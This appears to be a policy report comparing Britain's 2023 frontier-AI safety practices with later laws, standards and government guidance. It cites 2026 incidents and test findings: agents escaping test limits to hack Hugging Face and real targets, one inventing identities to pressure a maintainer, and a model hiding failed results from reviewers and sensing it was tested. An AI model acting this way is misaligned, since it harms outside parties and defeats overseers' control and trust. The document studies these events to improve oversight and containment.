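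AISI can test a model without the company's permission once its weights have been published. In 2026 it tested open-weight models from China, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a company can't undo publication, so these tests come too late to affect the most important decision, which is whether to publish the weights.

Voluntary access also makes comparisons incomplete. When AISI announced the Zero Energy results, it had tested only OpenAI's models on the range, though it expected to test other companies' models later. The results showed that two OpenAI models solved it, but not whether Anthropic's or Google's would have done so faster. Customers could even hold OpenAI's openness against it if they take the lack of results for its rivals as a good sign.

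AISI calls itself a research organisation within DSIT, and its papers, such as *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), are research. A developer that follows its safety-case template or safeguard principles gets none of the legal protection that comes with the Health and Safety Executive's approved codes. Even AISI's October 2026 statement on best practice for developers does not create duties. AISI's methods could still help a regulator write binding rules, because they are much closer to something an inspector could check than most of DSIT's 2023 text.

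The clearest gap is in identifying AI-generated material. None of the posts AISI listed between February 2024 and October 2026 has watermarking or records of origin as its stated subject. The closest is a June 2026 test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when a user asks. It covered text and speech, and five languages. Such disclosure helps someone talking to a chatbot, but not someone looking at a fake photograph online.

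AISI has also published little on protecting model weights from theft, a subject on which the NCSC and the NPSA have more expertise. It has written about securing its own test environments, partly because of an incident in 2026 in which agents it was testing acted against real people and organisations. It has shared a great deal about its own findings, but it hasn't produced a standard reporting form based on DSIT's list of what developers should tell governments before and during training. Such a form would be relatively easy to write, and without one each company still decides how much detail to give.

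## Which practices became law or formal standards

Many of the document's practices now have counterparts in the laws of California, New York and the European Union. Britain has no statute on frontier AI, and its closest successor to the document is a voluntary code on cyber security. The new laws are strongest on published frameworks and incident reports, for which they set deadlines and penalties that DSIT never proposed. None of them requires developers to fund safety research or to justify a training run to government before starting it.

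### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Unlike DSIT's definition of frontier AI, SB 53 sets a fixed threshold, which makes it easier for a company to tell whether the law applies to it. A fixed threshold also goes out of date, so a state department has to review the law's definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027.

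Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes:

- their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they apply
- how they use outside assessors
- how they protect unreleased model weights
- how they manage the risks of internal deployment

The disclosures required by the California law are close to DSIT's scaling process, with some of the security process added, but the law leaves their content to the company. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, so a company with very high thresholds can comply by describing them accurately.

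Most importantly, a large developer must now follow its own framework. If it doesn't, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The developer can still change the framework, provided it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore lawfully drop a general obligation to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments the following March, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, with the same computing threshold and nearly identical rules on frameworks. The law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) identifies several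 remaining differences. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days, and New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services with broad power to write rules, which California's agency lacks. This may be the most important difference, because the office could spell out details that the Act leaves vague. The office opened a registration portal for large developers on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027.

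A presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought California's and New York's could be prime targets.

### The EU's duties and its code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers must evaluate such models, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the models and the buildings and machines that hold them. The European Commission's AI Office can enforce these rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

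Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

The Act says little about how to carry out these duties. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, provides the detail. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act, as Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* explains. This makes the code more like HSE's guidance than DSIT's catalogue, which never had such a role. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which had contributed to the catalogue, described the chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

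A company that signs the code decides in advance what level of systemic risk it will accept, and goes ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable. Before release, it must send the AI Office a report on the model's characteristics and how it assessed and reduced the risks, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report also covers external evaluations, and the company must update it as the risks change. The code comes closer than any other current text to DSIT's full sequence of thresholds, tests, safeguards and reports.

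Google and OpenAI agreed to the code, but Meta refused, citing legal uncertainties and measures that it said went far beyond the Act, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it has given up the easiest way to show that it does.

The EU went furthest beyond DSIT on labelling. DSIT had asked companies only to research and explore it, but the AI Act requires companies whose systems generate sound, images, video or text to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. This duty covers small companies as well as frontier developers. Under the Act as adopted, it applies from 2 August 2026, though in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving systems already on the market until February 2027.

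The Act requires marking only as far as is technically feasible, so the duty may have little effect on short texts, which are hard to watermark.

### Britain's cyber security code

DSIT published a Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles apply to AI systems generally and cover every stage from design to disposal. They include identifying and protecting assets, securing supply chains, documenting data, models and prompts, testing before release, and monitoring system behaviour afterwards. Most of these measures resemble the first six security practices in the 2023 document. The code has no close equivalent to that document's advice on buildings and staff screening.

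The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and into a full European standard, EN 304 223, by January 2026. The standard states the principles in a form auditors can use, separating requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should"). It requires organisations to publish a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, a practice DSIT had asked for in 2023.

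A "shall" requirement in a standard binds only organisations that have adopted the standard or agreed to it in a contract. A bank could write EN 304 223 into a contract with an AI supplier far more easily than the 2023 document. But following EN 304 223 does not give a company a legal presumption that it complies with the AI Act.

### The nine processes beside their nearest successors

The table lists the closest match for each process. "Large developers" are those above the $500 million revenue threshold. The New York duties start on 1 January 2027.

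| Process and 2023 wording in brief | Nearest duty or standard | Who must comply | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability scaling:** set thresholds and safeguards in advance, prepare to pause | Published framework (California, New York); advance decision on acceptable risk (EU code) | Large developers; signatories of the EU code | State penalties; the AI Office, through the Act |
| **Evaluations:** test throughout the lifecycle, admit outside evaluators | Evaluation and adversarial testing (AI Act) | Developers of systemic-risk models | EU fines |
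| **Reporting:** inform governments before and during training and at release | Model report before release (EU code); public report at release and incident reports (California, New York) | Signatories; frontier developers | The AI Office; state penalties for large developers |
| **Security:** protect suppliers, staff and assets, including weights | Adequate cyber security (AI Act); UK cyber code and EN 304 223 | Developers of systemic-risk models; anyone who adopts the code or standard | EU fines; contracts, if any |
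| **Vulnerabilities:** give outsiders a clear way to report flaws | Published disclosure policy (UK cyber code and EN 304 223) | Anyone who adopts them | Contracts, if any |
| **Identifiers:** research watermarks, explore output databases | Machine-readable marking (AI Act) | Companies whose systems generate content | National authorities, with fines |
| **Research:** conduct research to advance AI safety | None | No one | Nothing |
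| **Misuse:** filter, monitor, prepare for rapid withdrawal | Duty to reduce systemic risk (AI Act), with filters and staged access as examples in the code | Developers of systemic-risk models | EU fines |
| **Training data:** audit it, remove harmful material, invite scrutiny | Public summary of training content (AI Act); published data documentation (California) | Developers of general-purpose models; developers of generative AI offered to Californians | EU fines; California law |

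Laws and formal standards match the document least closely on training data. European and Californian rules require companies to tell the public what kinds of data they used, mainly for the benefit of copyright holders and users. DSIT had wanted companies to search the data for weapons instructions and remove them. The EU code lists data filtering as one possible safeguard, but signatories may choose others.

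The vulnerability process has fared little better, because the cyber standard is concerned with security flaws and not with problems such as biased answers.

### An invented incident and its deadlines

A hypothetical case shows how these regimes differ. A developer with $2 billion in revenue has signed the EU code and sells a frontier model in Europe and the United States. Its own staff use the same model for research. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers discover that an agent running on the model left its test environment overnight, broke into a Belgian hospital's network and permanently damaged essential systems. One patient was injured because treatment came late, and others are still in danger.

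| Regime | Who should hear about it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York, because lives are in danger | A suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency | Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m. (24 hours) |
| EU code, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Wednesday 3 March (2 days) |
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m. (72 hours) |
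| California | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 16 March (15 days) |
| United Kingdom | No one, under any law on frontier AI | None |
| 2023 catalogue | A "relevant government authority" | "As soon as possible" |

If the agent had also taken personal data about people in Britain, data protection law could require a report to the Information Commissioner's Office within 72 hours. The same duty would apply if a human hacker had taken the data. The developer would probably tell AISI as well, but no law would require it to.

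The deadlines also start at different moments. Suppose the engineers only suspect their agent on Monday and don't confirm it until Friday. In New York, the 72 hours begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a reportable incident has occurred, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. That could well be Monday. California counts from when the incident is discovered, so the company could argue that it has until 20 March. New York's wording is better because it gives a company less reason to investigate slowly.

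The EU code's two-day deadline applies only to developers that have signed the code. The AI Act itself requires a report "without undue delay", which is barely more precise than DSIT's phrase, although a regulator can fine a company that takes too long. Both American state laws require smaller frontier developers to report, but their main penalties apply only to companies above the revenue threshold.

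If hospital staff notice the agent and shut it out before it harms anyone or damages anything, the incident is still reportable under the 2023 text as a near-miss, provided the harm would have been substantial. The American laws define a "critical safety incident" much more narrowly, and loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under those laws, the developer would have to report the hospital case only if the model had deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

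The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cyber security breaches. This might cover the failed attack, in which case the developer could have until 6 March. But Latham & Watkins noted that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open, and a company that didn't want to report could argue that this breach wasn't serious. The Commission has tried to encourage reporting. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, it says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

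If someone steals a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, neither American law requires an incident report. DSIT wanted governments to be told about any compromise of a developer's security, and the EU code counts the theft of weights as a serious breach.

SB 53's definition of a reportable incident has already proved too narrow in one case. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. California said that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, so its reporting deadline and penalty did not apply. DSIT's broader definition would very probably have included the incident, but its document had no legal force.

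### Practices that no regime has adopted

DSIT had suggested that developers justify a training run to government beforehand, but no regime in the table requires this. New York comes closest in timing, because a large developer must file a statement before it develops a frontier model in the state. But the statement lists business names, addresses, owners and contacts, and contains nothing about risk. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, which can happen before training ends, but the notice doesn't include a justification for the model.

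The EU code's model report does include such a case, but the report is due only before release, which is too late for dangers that arise during training or internal deployment. California and New York instead require large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Neither law gives the state power to stop the work if a summary reveals a problem.

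Several other practices have no binding counterpart:

- reports of near-misses in general
- audits of training data by outsiders
- searchable databases of a model's outputs
- defensive tools that are ready before a risky release
- rehearsals of a rapid withdrawal

Withdrawal could be the next practice to become law. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly, but Governor Newsom vetoed it (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). In November 2026, Newsom's administration recommended verified shutdown protocols and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also calls for baseline standards set by the state and independent testing during training, development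 and deployment. These recommendations are not yet law. If the legislature adopted them, California would have a check on training runs that goes beyond DSIT's request for an explanation.

For now, Moses points out, nothing in California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

### Duties the catalogue lacked

The clearest omission from the 2023 document is protection for whistleblowers. DSIT wanted outsiders to be able to verify a company's conduct, but the people who work at a developer are the most likely to know if it has ignored its own threshold. The document discussed insiders at some length, but only as a security risk.

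SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to public safety, or a breach of the law, to the Attorney General, federal authorities or managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

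SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and discovers a cover-up may not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributed the narrow coverage to late amendments. "Illusion" is a little strong, since California's general whistleblower law still applies to other employees, but they cannot use SB 53's new anonymous channel. The EU code also calls for signatories to protect whistleblowers, while DWT's detailed account of the New York law mentions no such protection.

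The American laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they bar large developers from misleading the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. This addresses a weakness in every review of company policies since 2023, because reviewers had to score what companies wrote and could not punish them for false statements. SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

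Both states also let members of the public report incidents, whereas DSIT's incident reports all came from the developer. If the developer in the invented case did not report an incident, someone at the hospital could tell the authorities directly.

### Resemblance and descent

These laws overlap with the catalogue, but this doesn't show that legislators took anything from it. In SB 53's findings, which explain why it acted, the California legislature credits the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of experts convened by Newsom, and doesn't mention the British document. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, named the same source in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The legislature also observes in the findings that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice.

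This suggests that California's law developed by a different route, from company frameworks through the working group. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) trace SB 53's general approach to the working group's report and write that the law then inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. Anthropic's framework, which is at the start of this route, predates the catalogue.

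The EU's labelling duty also dates back to at least June 2023, when the European Parliament voted to make generative AI systems disclose that their content was artificial, four months before DSIT asked companies to look into the subject.

The strongest argument for British influence on the EU code is that two of the vice-chairs who helped write it had connections to UK AI policy. Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had contributed to the catalogue, and DSIT cited one of his papers in it. Nitarshan Rajkumar had advised Britain's Technology Secretary in 2023. They could easily have used ideas from the catalogue in the code without citing it. But Anderljung had also co-written *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which predates the catalogue, so he didn't need DSIT's text to bring that paper's ideas into the code.

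The British cyber security code resembles the catalogue most closely, probably mainly because both drew on the NCSC. DSIT published both documents, but it based the code on guidelines that the NCSC issued with foreign partners in November 2023, a month after the catalogue.

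## The incidents of 2026 and the guidance that followed

Most duties in the new laws concern models that developers have released or are about to release. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened earlier in development, while companies and AISI were training or testing models. The UK government had recognised in 2023 that a model could do harm before its release, and it wanted developers to report such cases. But it gave little advice on how to contain an agent during a test, how to notice that the agent had gone beyond its task, or when it was safe to resume.

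### Agents that acted against real targets

In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed cases of its models escaping their constraints during hacking tests.

On 4 August, AISI disclosed that agents in its own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, reported that the agents ran on Anthropic and OpenAI models. AISI had connected them to the internet to give them the tools a human attacker has, and in a small number of runs they used the connection against real systems. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project and, without being told to deceive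 anyone, invented online identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

The 2023 catalogue is a poor guide to this kind of accident. When DSIT discussed the risks of giving outsiders access to a model, it was thinking of theft, and it suggested an interface that stops evaluators from downloading the model. That protects the weights, but not a stranger whose software project an agent attacks over an ordinary internet connection. DSIT also wrote its advice on incident reports for developers. AISI was the evaluator, so it is unclear whether the advice applied to AISI, but it published an account anyway.

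DSIT did ask developers to test for controllability, which the AISI agents clearly lacked. But it treated controllability as something to measure, and hardly considered that harm could occur during the test itself.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, describes three changes made with support from the NCSC. AISI tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reassessed how it designs the tests and the environments they run in. It then resumed most of its testing, about eight weeks after the disclosure.

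Tighter controls on internet access may lead tests to underestimate an agent, because an agent that can't reach the internet is less like a real attacker. Underestimation was DSIT's main worry about evaluations. Testers could build better imitations of the outside world, but the Zero Energy range took AISI five months to build, and the first strong model tested on it succeeded.

### Two companies that paused

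In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that its frontier training now runs with no live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a model's output during a training job within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

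DSIT had asked developers to decide how quickly they could withdraw a model but had not suggested a time. OpenAI's figure of 35 seconds applies to a job inside the company, not a released product, but DSIT's document needed a figure of this kind, which an outsider could check by asking to see a drill and timing it.

OpenAI's September pause followed an incident rather than a test result that crossed a risk threshold, which is the trigger in DSIT's scaling process. A developer that had prepared only for bad test scores might have had no plan for a pause like this, even if it had followed all seven scaling practices.

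OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, and it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff and on to release. This is close to one of DSIT's most demanding requests, that a developer explain before training why the risk of the run is acceptable. If the model may already be able to break into well-protected networks, the developer has to base that explanation on containment and monitoring, not on the model's lack of ability. A research model that gets online is therefore direct evidence against the explanation. DSIT also wanted governments to receive the explanation, but no British law requires OpenAI to show its safety cases to anyone.

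Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its general obligation to do so, though no incident had prompted it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

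The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay's effect in a reply to Amodei and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic continues, and other companies have not stopped. But DSIT proposed pauses so that a company's safeguards could catch up with its models, not to slow the whole field, and six weeks of security work may be worth having even if the forecast is right.

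Both companies decided for themselves when to stop, for how long, and what would count as ready. That is a weakness if the next pause is much more expensive than these.

### AISI's statement of 12 October

In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. Three weeks later, the AI Security Institute published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the closest thing to the catalogue update that ministers promised in 2024.

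AISI says that AI has advanced faster than several of the practices people use to manage its risks and oversee it, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. It therefore calls for new technical practices and controls, and wants to work with developers and others to establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

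DSIT covered a model's whole life, including training and internal deployment, but its most detailed advice was about customers: filters, identity checks, logs, bans and withdrawal. AISI concentrates on what happens inside the company before there are any customers. The summer's events justify that focus, since none of the practices against misuse would have helped Hugging Face.

AISI also has better evidence than DSIT had, from three years of testing models and from work with industry and its American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

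The status of frontier AI safety guidance has changed very little since 2023. AISI describes best practice as something it hopes to help establish, a more careful use of the phrase than in the Seoul commitments. A developer that follows AISI's advice still can't treat it as recognised good practice, because AISI enforces nothing and no regulator has adopted the advice.

AISI hopes to feed its work into formal standards. Standards bodies have procedures for revising what they publish, which DSIT's list never had. Britain's cyber security code for AI has already fed into formal standards, but the technical content of frontier AI safety is much less settled, so standardising it will probably take longer.

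### Ten American practices for incidents

In the same month, three American agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives advice on incidents during training and evaluation. The agencies were the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the standards agency NIST, through CAISSI, which is part of NIST. The document uses the term "super intelligence" for the advanced systems it covers. Its practices are voluntary and are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Those organisations include developers and evaluators such as AISI.

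The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and so compromises the limits its operator has set. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Both definitions depend on whether the operator stayed in control, whereas DSIT's definition of an incident depended mainly on harm.

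The two definitions catch different cases:

- An agent breaks into an outside company's server during a test, looks around and leaves. The agencies would very likely count this as a control incident. DSIT would count it only if it had caused substantial harm or come close.
- An agent tries to reach a forbidden address and a gateway blocks it. This could be a near-miss for the agencies, and is probably nothing in DSIT's terms.
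- A criminal tricks a released model into attacking a hospital. DSIT would want a report. The agencies would not treat it as a control incident, because an adversary gave the instructions.

A developer that wanted to learn from its mistakes would need both. The American definition is better for the agencies' purpose, because an agent that ignores its limits without causing damage may cause a great deal the next time.

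The first practice, on technical controls, is the most detailed advice on containment from any government discussed here. Operators should give an agent access only to the information, systems and tools its task requires, and tell it clearly where the task ends. They should limit its network access, where possible to a list of approved addresses, and send the traffic through a monitored gateway. They should look especially hard for any channel through which an agent could copy model weights or run a model without supervision, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

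The agencies recommend having both people and AI systems test these controls before operators rely on them. They say operators should use AI for this testing only where an action outside its task could not harm critical systems. That caution applies to any company that, like OpenAI, uses its strongest models to test its own containment.

The table compares all ten practices with the 2023 text.

| Key practice, October 2026 | Nearest advice in the 2023 catalogue | Main difference |
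|---|---|---|
| 1. Design and implement technical controls | Security practices for suppliers, buildings, staff and computers | DSIT wanted to protect the model from intruders; the agencies also treat the model as a possible intruder |
| 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Drills for withdrawing a model | DSIT's drills were for misuse by customers |
| 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Monitoring of customers' requests | The agencies want operators to watch the agents |
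| 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Red teaming of filters and random audits of logs | A similar idea, which DSIT applied to misuse filters |
| 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence | Keeping logs for investigations of misuse | DSIT weighed this against customers' privacy, a smaller concern in a test |
| 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Preparing to pause training or withdraw a model | DSIT had the model in mind, and not a single agent that has to stop at once |
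| 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Proceeding only with agreed safeguards in place | DSIT gave no advice on restarting after an incident |
| 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Telling affected companies about flaws that have no fix | DSIT did not discuss the victims of an agent |
| 9. Notify government | Incident reports, including near-misses | Close match |
| 10. Share information publicly | Public summaries that leave out dangerous details | Close match |

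DSIT's text holds up best on reporting and is weakest on the control of agents, which is understandable because AI systems could do little on their own in 2023. Its practice on insiders comes closest to the American view. DSIT was writing about people there, but an agent with a login and access to internal systems raises much the same problem as a member of staff.

The agencies left the difficult question of how to score an incident's severity for later work. Until there is a common scale, each company has to decide for itself whether an agent's action was "significant". DSIT left a similar gap by not defining substantial harm.

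### Ten gaps in the British system

By then MPs had begun to ask whether advice was enough. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the Minister for AI about the Hugging Face hack. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Ten days later Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted a new oversight body with powers over the whole AI supply chain.

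A third committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, examined frontier models in more detail. Its inquiry began on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, as it announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded to them, and AISI and senior officials appeared last. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on 18 November and lists ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety.

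| Gap | What DSIT asked of developers in 2023 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Set thresholds and a standard for residual risk | Any level set by government |
| 2. Statutory powers for access to models | Give outside evaluators access, with enough time | Any power to insist |
| 3. Independent verification of safety claims | Let outsiders verify that the company follows its policy | A method, and anyone responsible for doing it |
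| 4. Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | Assess and test models during training; secure them before internal use | Detailed advice on containing agents |
| 5. Safety evidence before release | Assess risks and share the results before release | A reviewer who could reject the evidence |
| 6. Mandatory incident reporting | Report incidents and near-misses | A deadline, and any penalty for silence |
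| 7. Power to restrict or halt deployment | Prepare to pause training or withdraw a model | Anyone outside the company who could order it |
| 8. Safeguards for irreversible release | Release in stages; weigh the risks of publishing weights | A level of risk that rules out publication |
| 9. Liability and redress | Nothing | The whole subject |
| 10. Protection for whistleblowers | Nothing | The whole subject |

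DSIT had therefore covered the subject of eight of the ten gaps in some form. For those eight, the MPs mostly want someone other than the developer to have the authority to define the acceptable risk, see the model, check the claims and, if necessary, stop the release. A better list of practices would not have provided that authority. The main exception is containment, on which the 2023 text gave too little guidance even for a developer that wanted to follow it.

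The disagreement is greatest over acceptable risk. DSIT let each developer choose its own standard for residual risk. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that decisions about which risks society should accept must ultimately rest with government, accountable to Parliament. SaferAI's review of company frameworks gives this some support. None of the twelve companies had said how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable, so someone else may have to set that threshold if companies won't.

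The MPs thought five approaches might be necessary together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights with remedies
- criminal offences for using models to do harm
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

A statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm, like the general duty in the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, would make the biggest difference to documents like the catalogue. It would give a regulator a reason to review lists such as DSIT's or AISI's and decide which items to recognise. Without it, the only legal duties the practices can satisfy are those in existing law on safety at work.

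The committee presented its proposals as good for the economy. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to annual growth in British labour productivity, and argued that people will not adopt AI they don't trust. That is plausible, but the economic argument depends on whether the rules work, because trust could also fall if a new law failed to prevent a serious incident.

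### The letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks, and his office published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that companies are now using AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain", but believed that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

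In the letter, quoted in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026), the directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques could ensure the safety of more capable systems.

Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

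These numbers undermine one of DSIT's assumptions. DSIT gave internal deployment as an example of small-scale use, which needed good security but fewer safeguards than public release. Once AI leads a quarter of a company's research, internal deployment is no longer small-scale, and the people DSIT expected to check one another's work are partly checking the work of AI agents.

AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that it would be risky to have AI do the checking as well. According to Faisal, the model hid failed results from reviewers. It also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The second figure is more worrying because more information would normally help a reviewer. In 85% of runs the model suspected that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in a test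 is weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

Burnham answered on 30 November, before the Liaison Committee, a group of select committee chairs who question the Prime Minister. He named four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to reach during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), they are:

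- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

DSIT's text already covers the first three in more detail, except for the fast deadline for reports. The fourth resembles the White House promise to build AI for society's greatest problems, which DSIT left out of its list.

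He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to be transparent and responsible. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government plans to pass, would require essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A hospital might therefore have to report an attack by an AI agent within a day, but no British law on frontier AI would require the company that was testing the agent to do the same.

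Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, welcomed the four principles and said they echoed his committee's report. According to the transcript he published (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*), he then asked whether the companies would really go along with them, because Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading companies, including Anthropic, had told him that intervention was needed.

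### Voluntary practice or statute

A voluntary system has advantages for Britain. The committee noted that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. A company that disliked a British law could sell its new models elsewhere first. AISI's influence comes from its expertise and its usefulness to developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Staff may also speak less freely to an institute that could fine their company.

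Voluntary guidance is also quick. The American agencies published their ten practices about three months after the Hugging Face hack, and expected new technical solutions to keep changing the details. New York's law, by comparison, takes effect more than a year after the governor first signed it. If a legislature had written containment rules in 2024, it would probably have designed them for chatbots.

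Companies have also recently offered more than the law requires. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes that the chief executives of frontier companies have committed to hosting independent assessors with employee-like access to internal systems, staff and documents. DSIT had asked only for access to models and the products around them. An embedded assessor could examine how a company monitors its own agents, which nobody can do by prompting a model from outside. GovAI recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a clear procedure for raising serious concerns.

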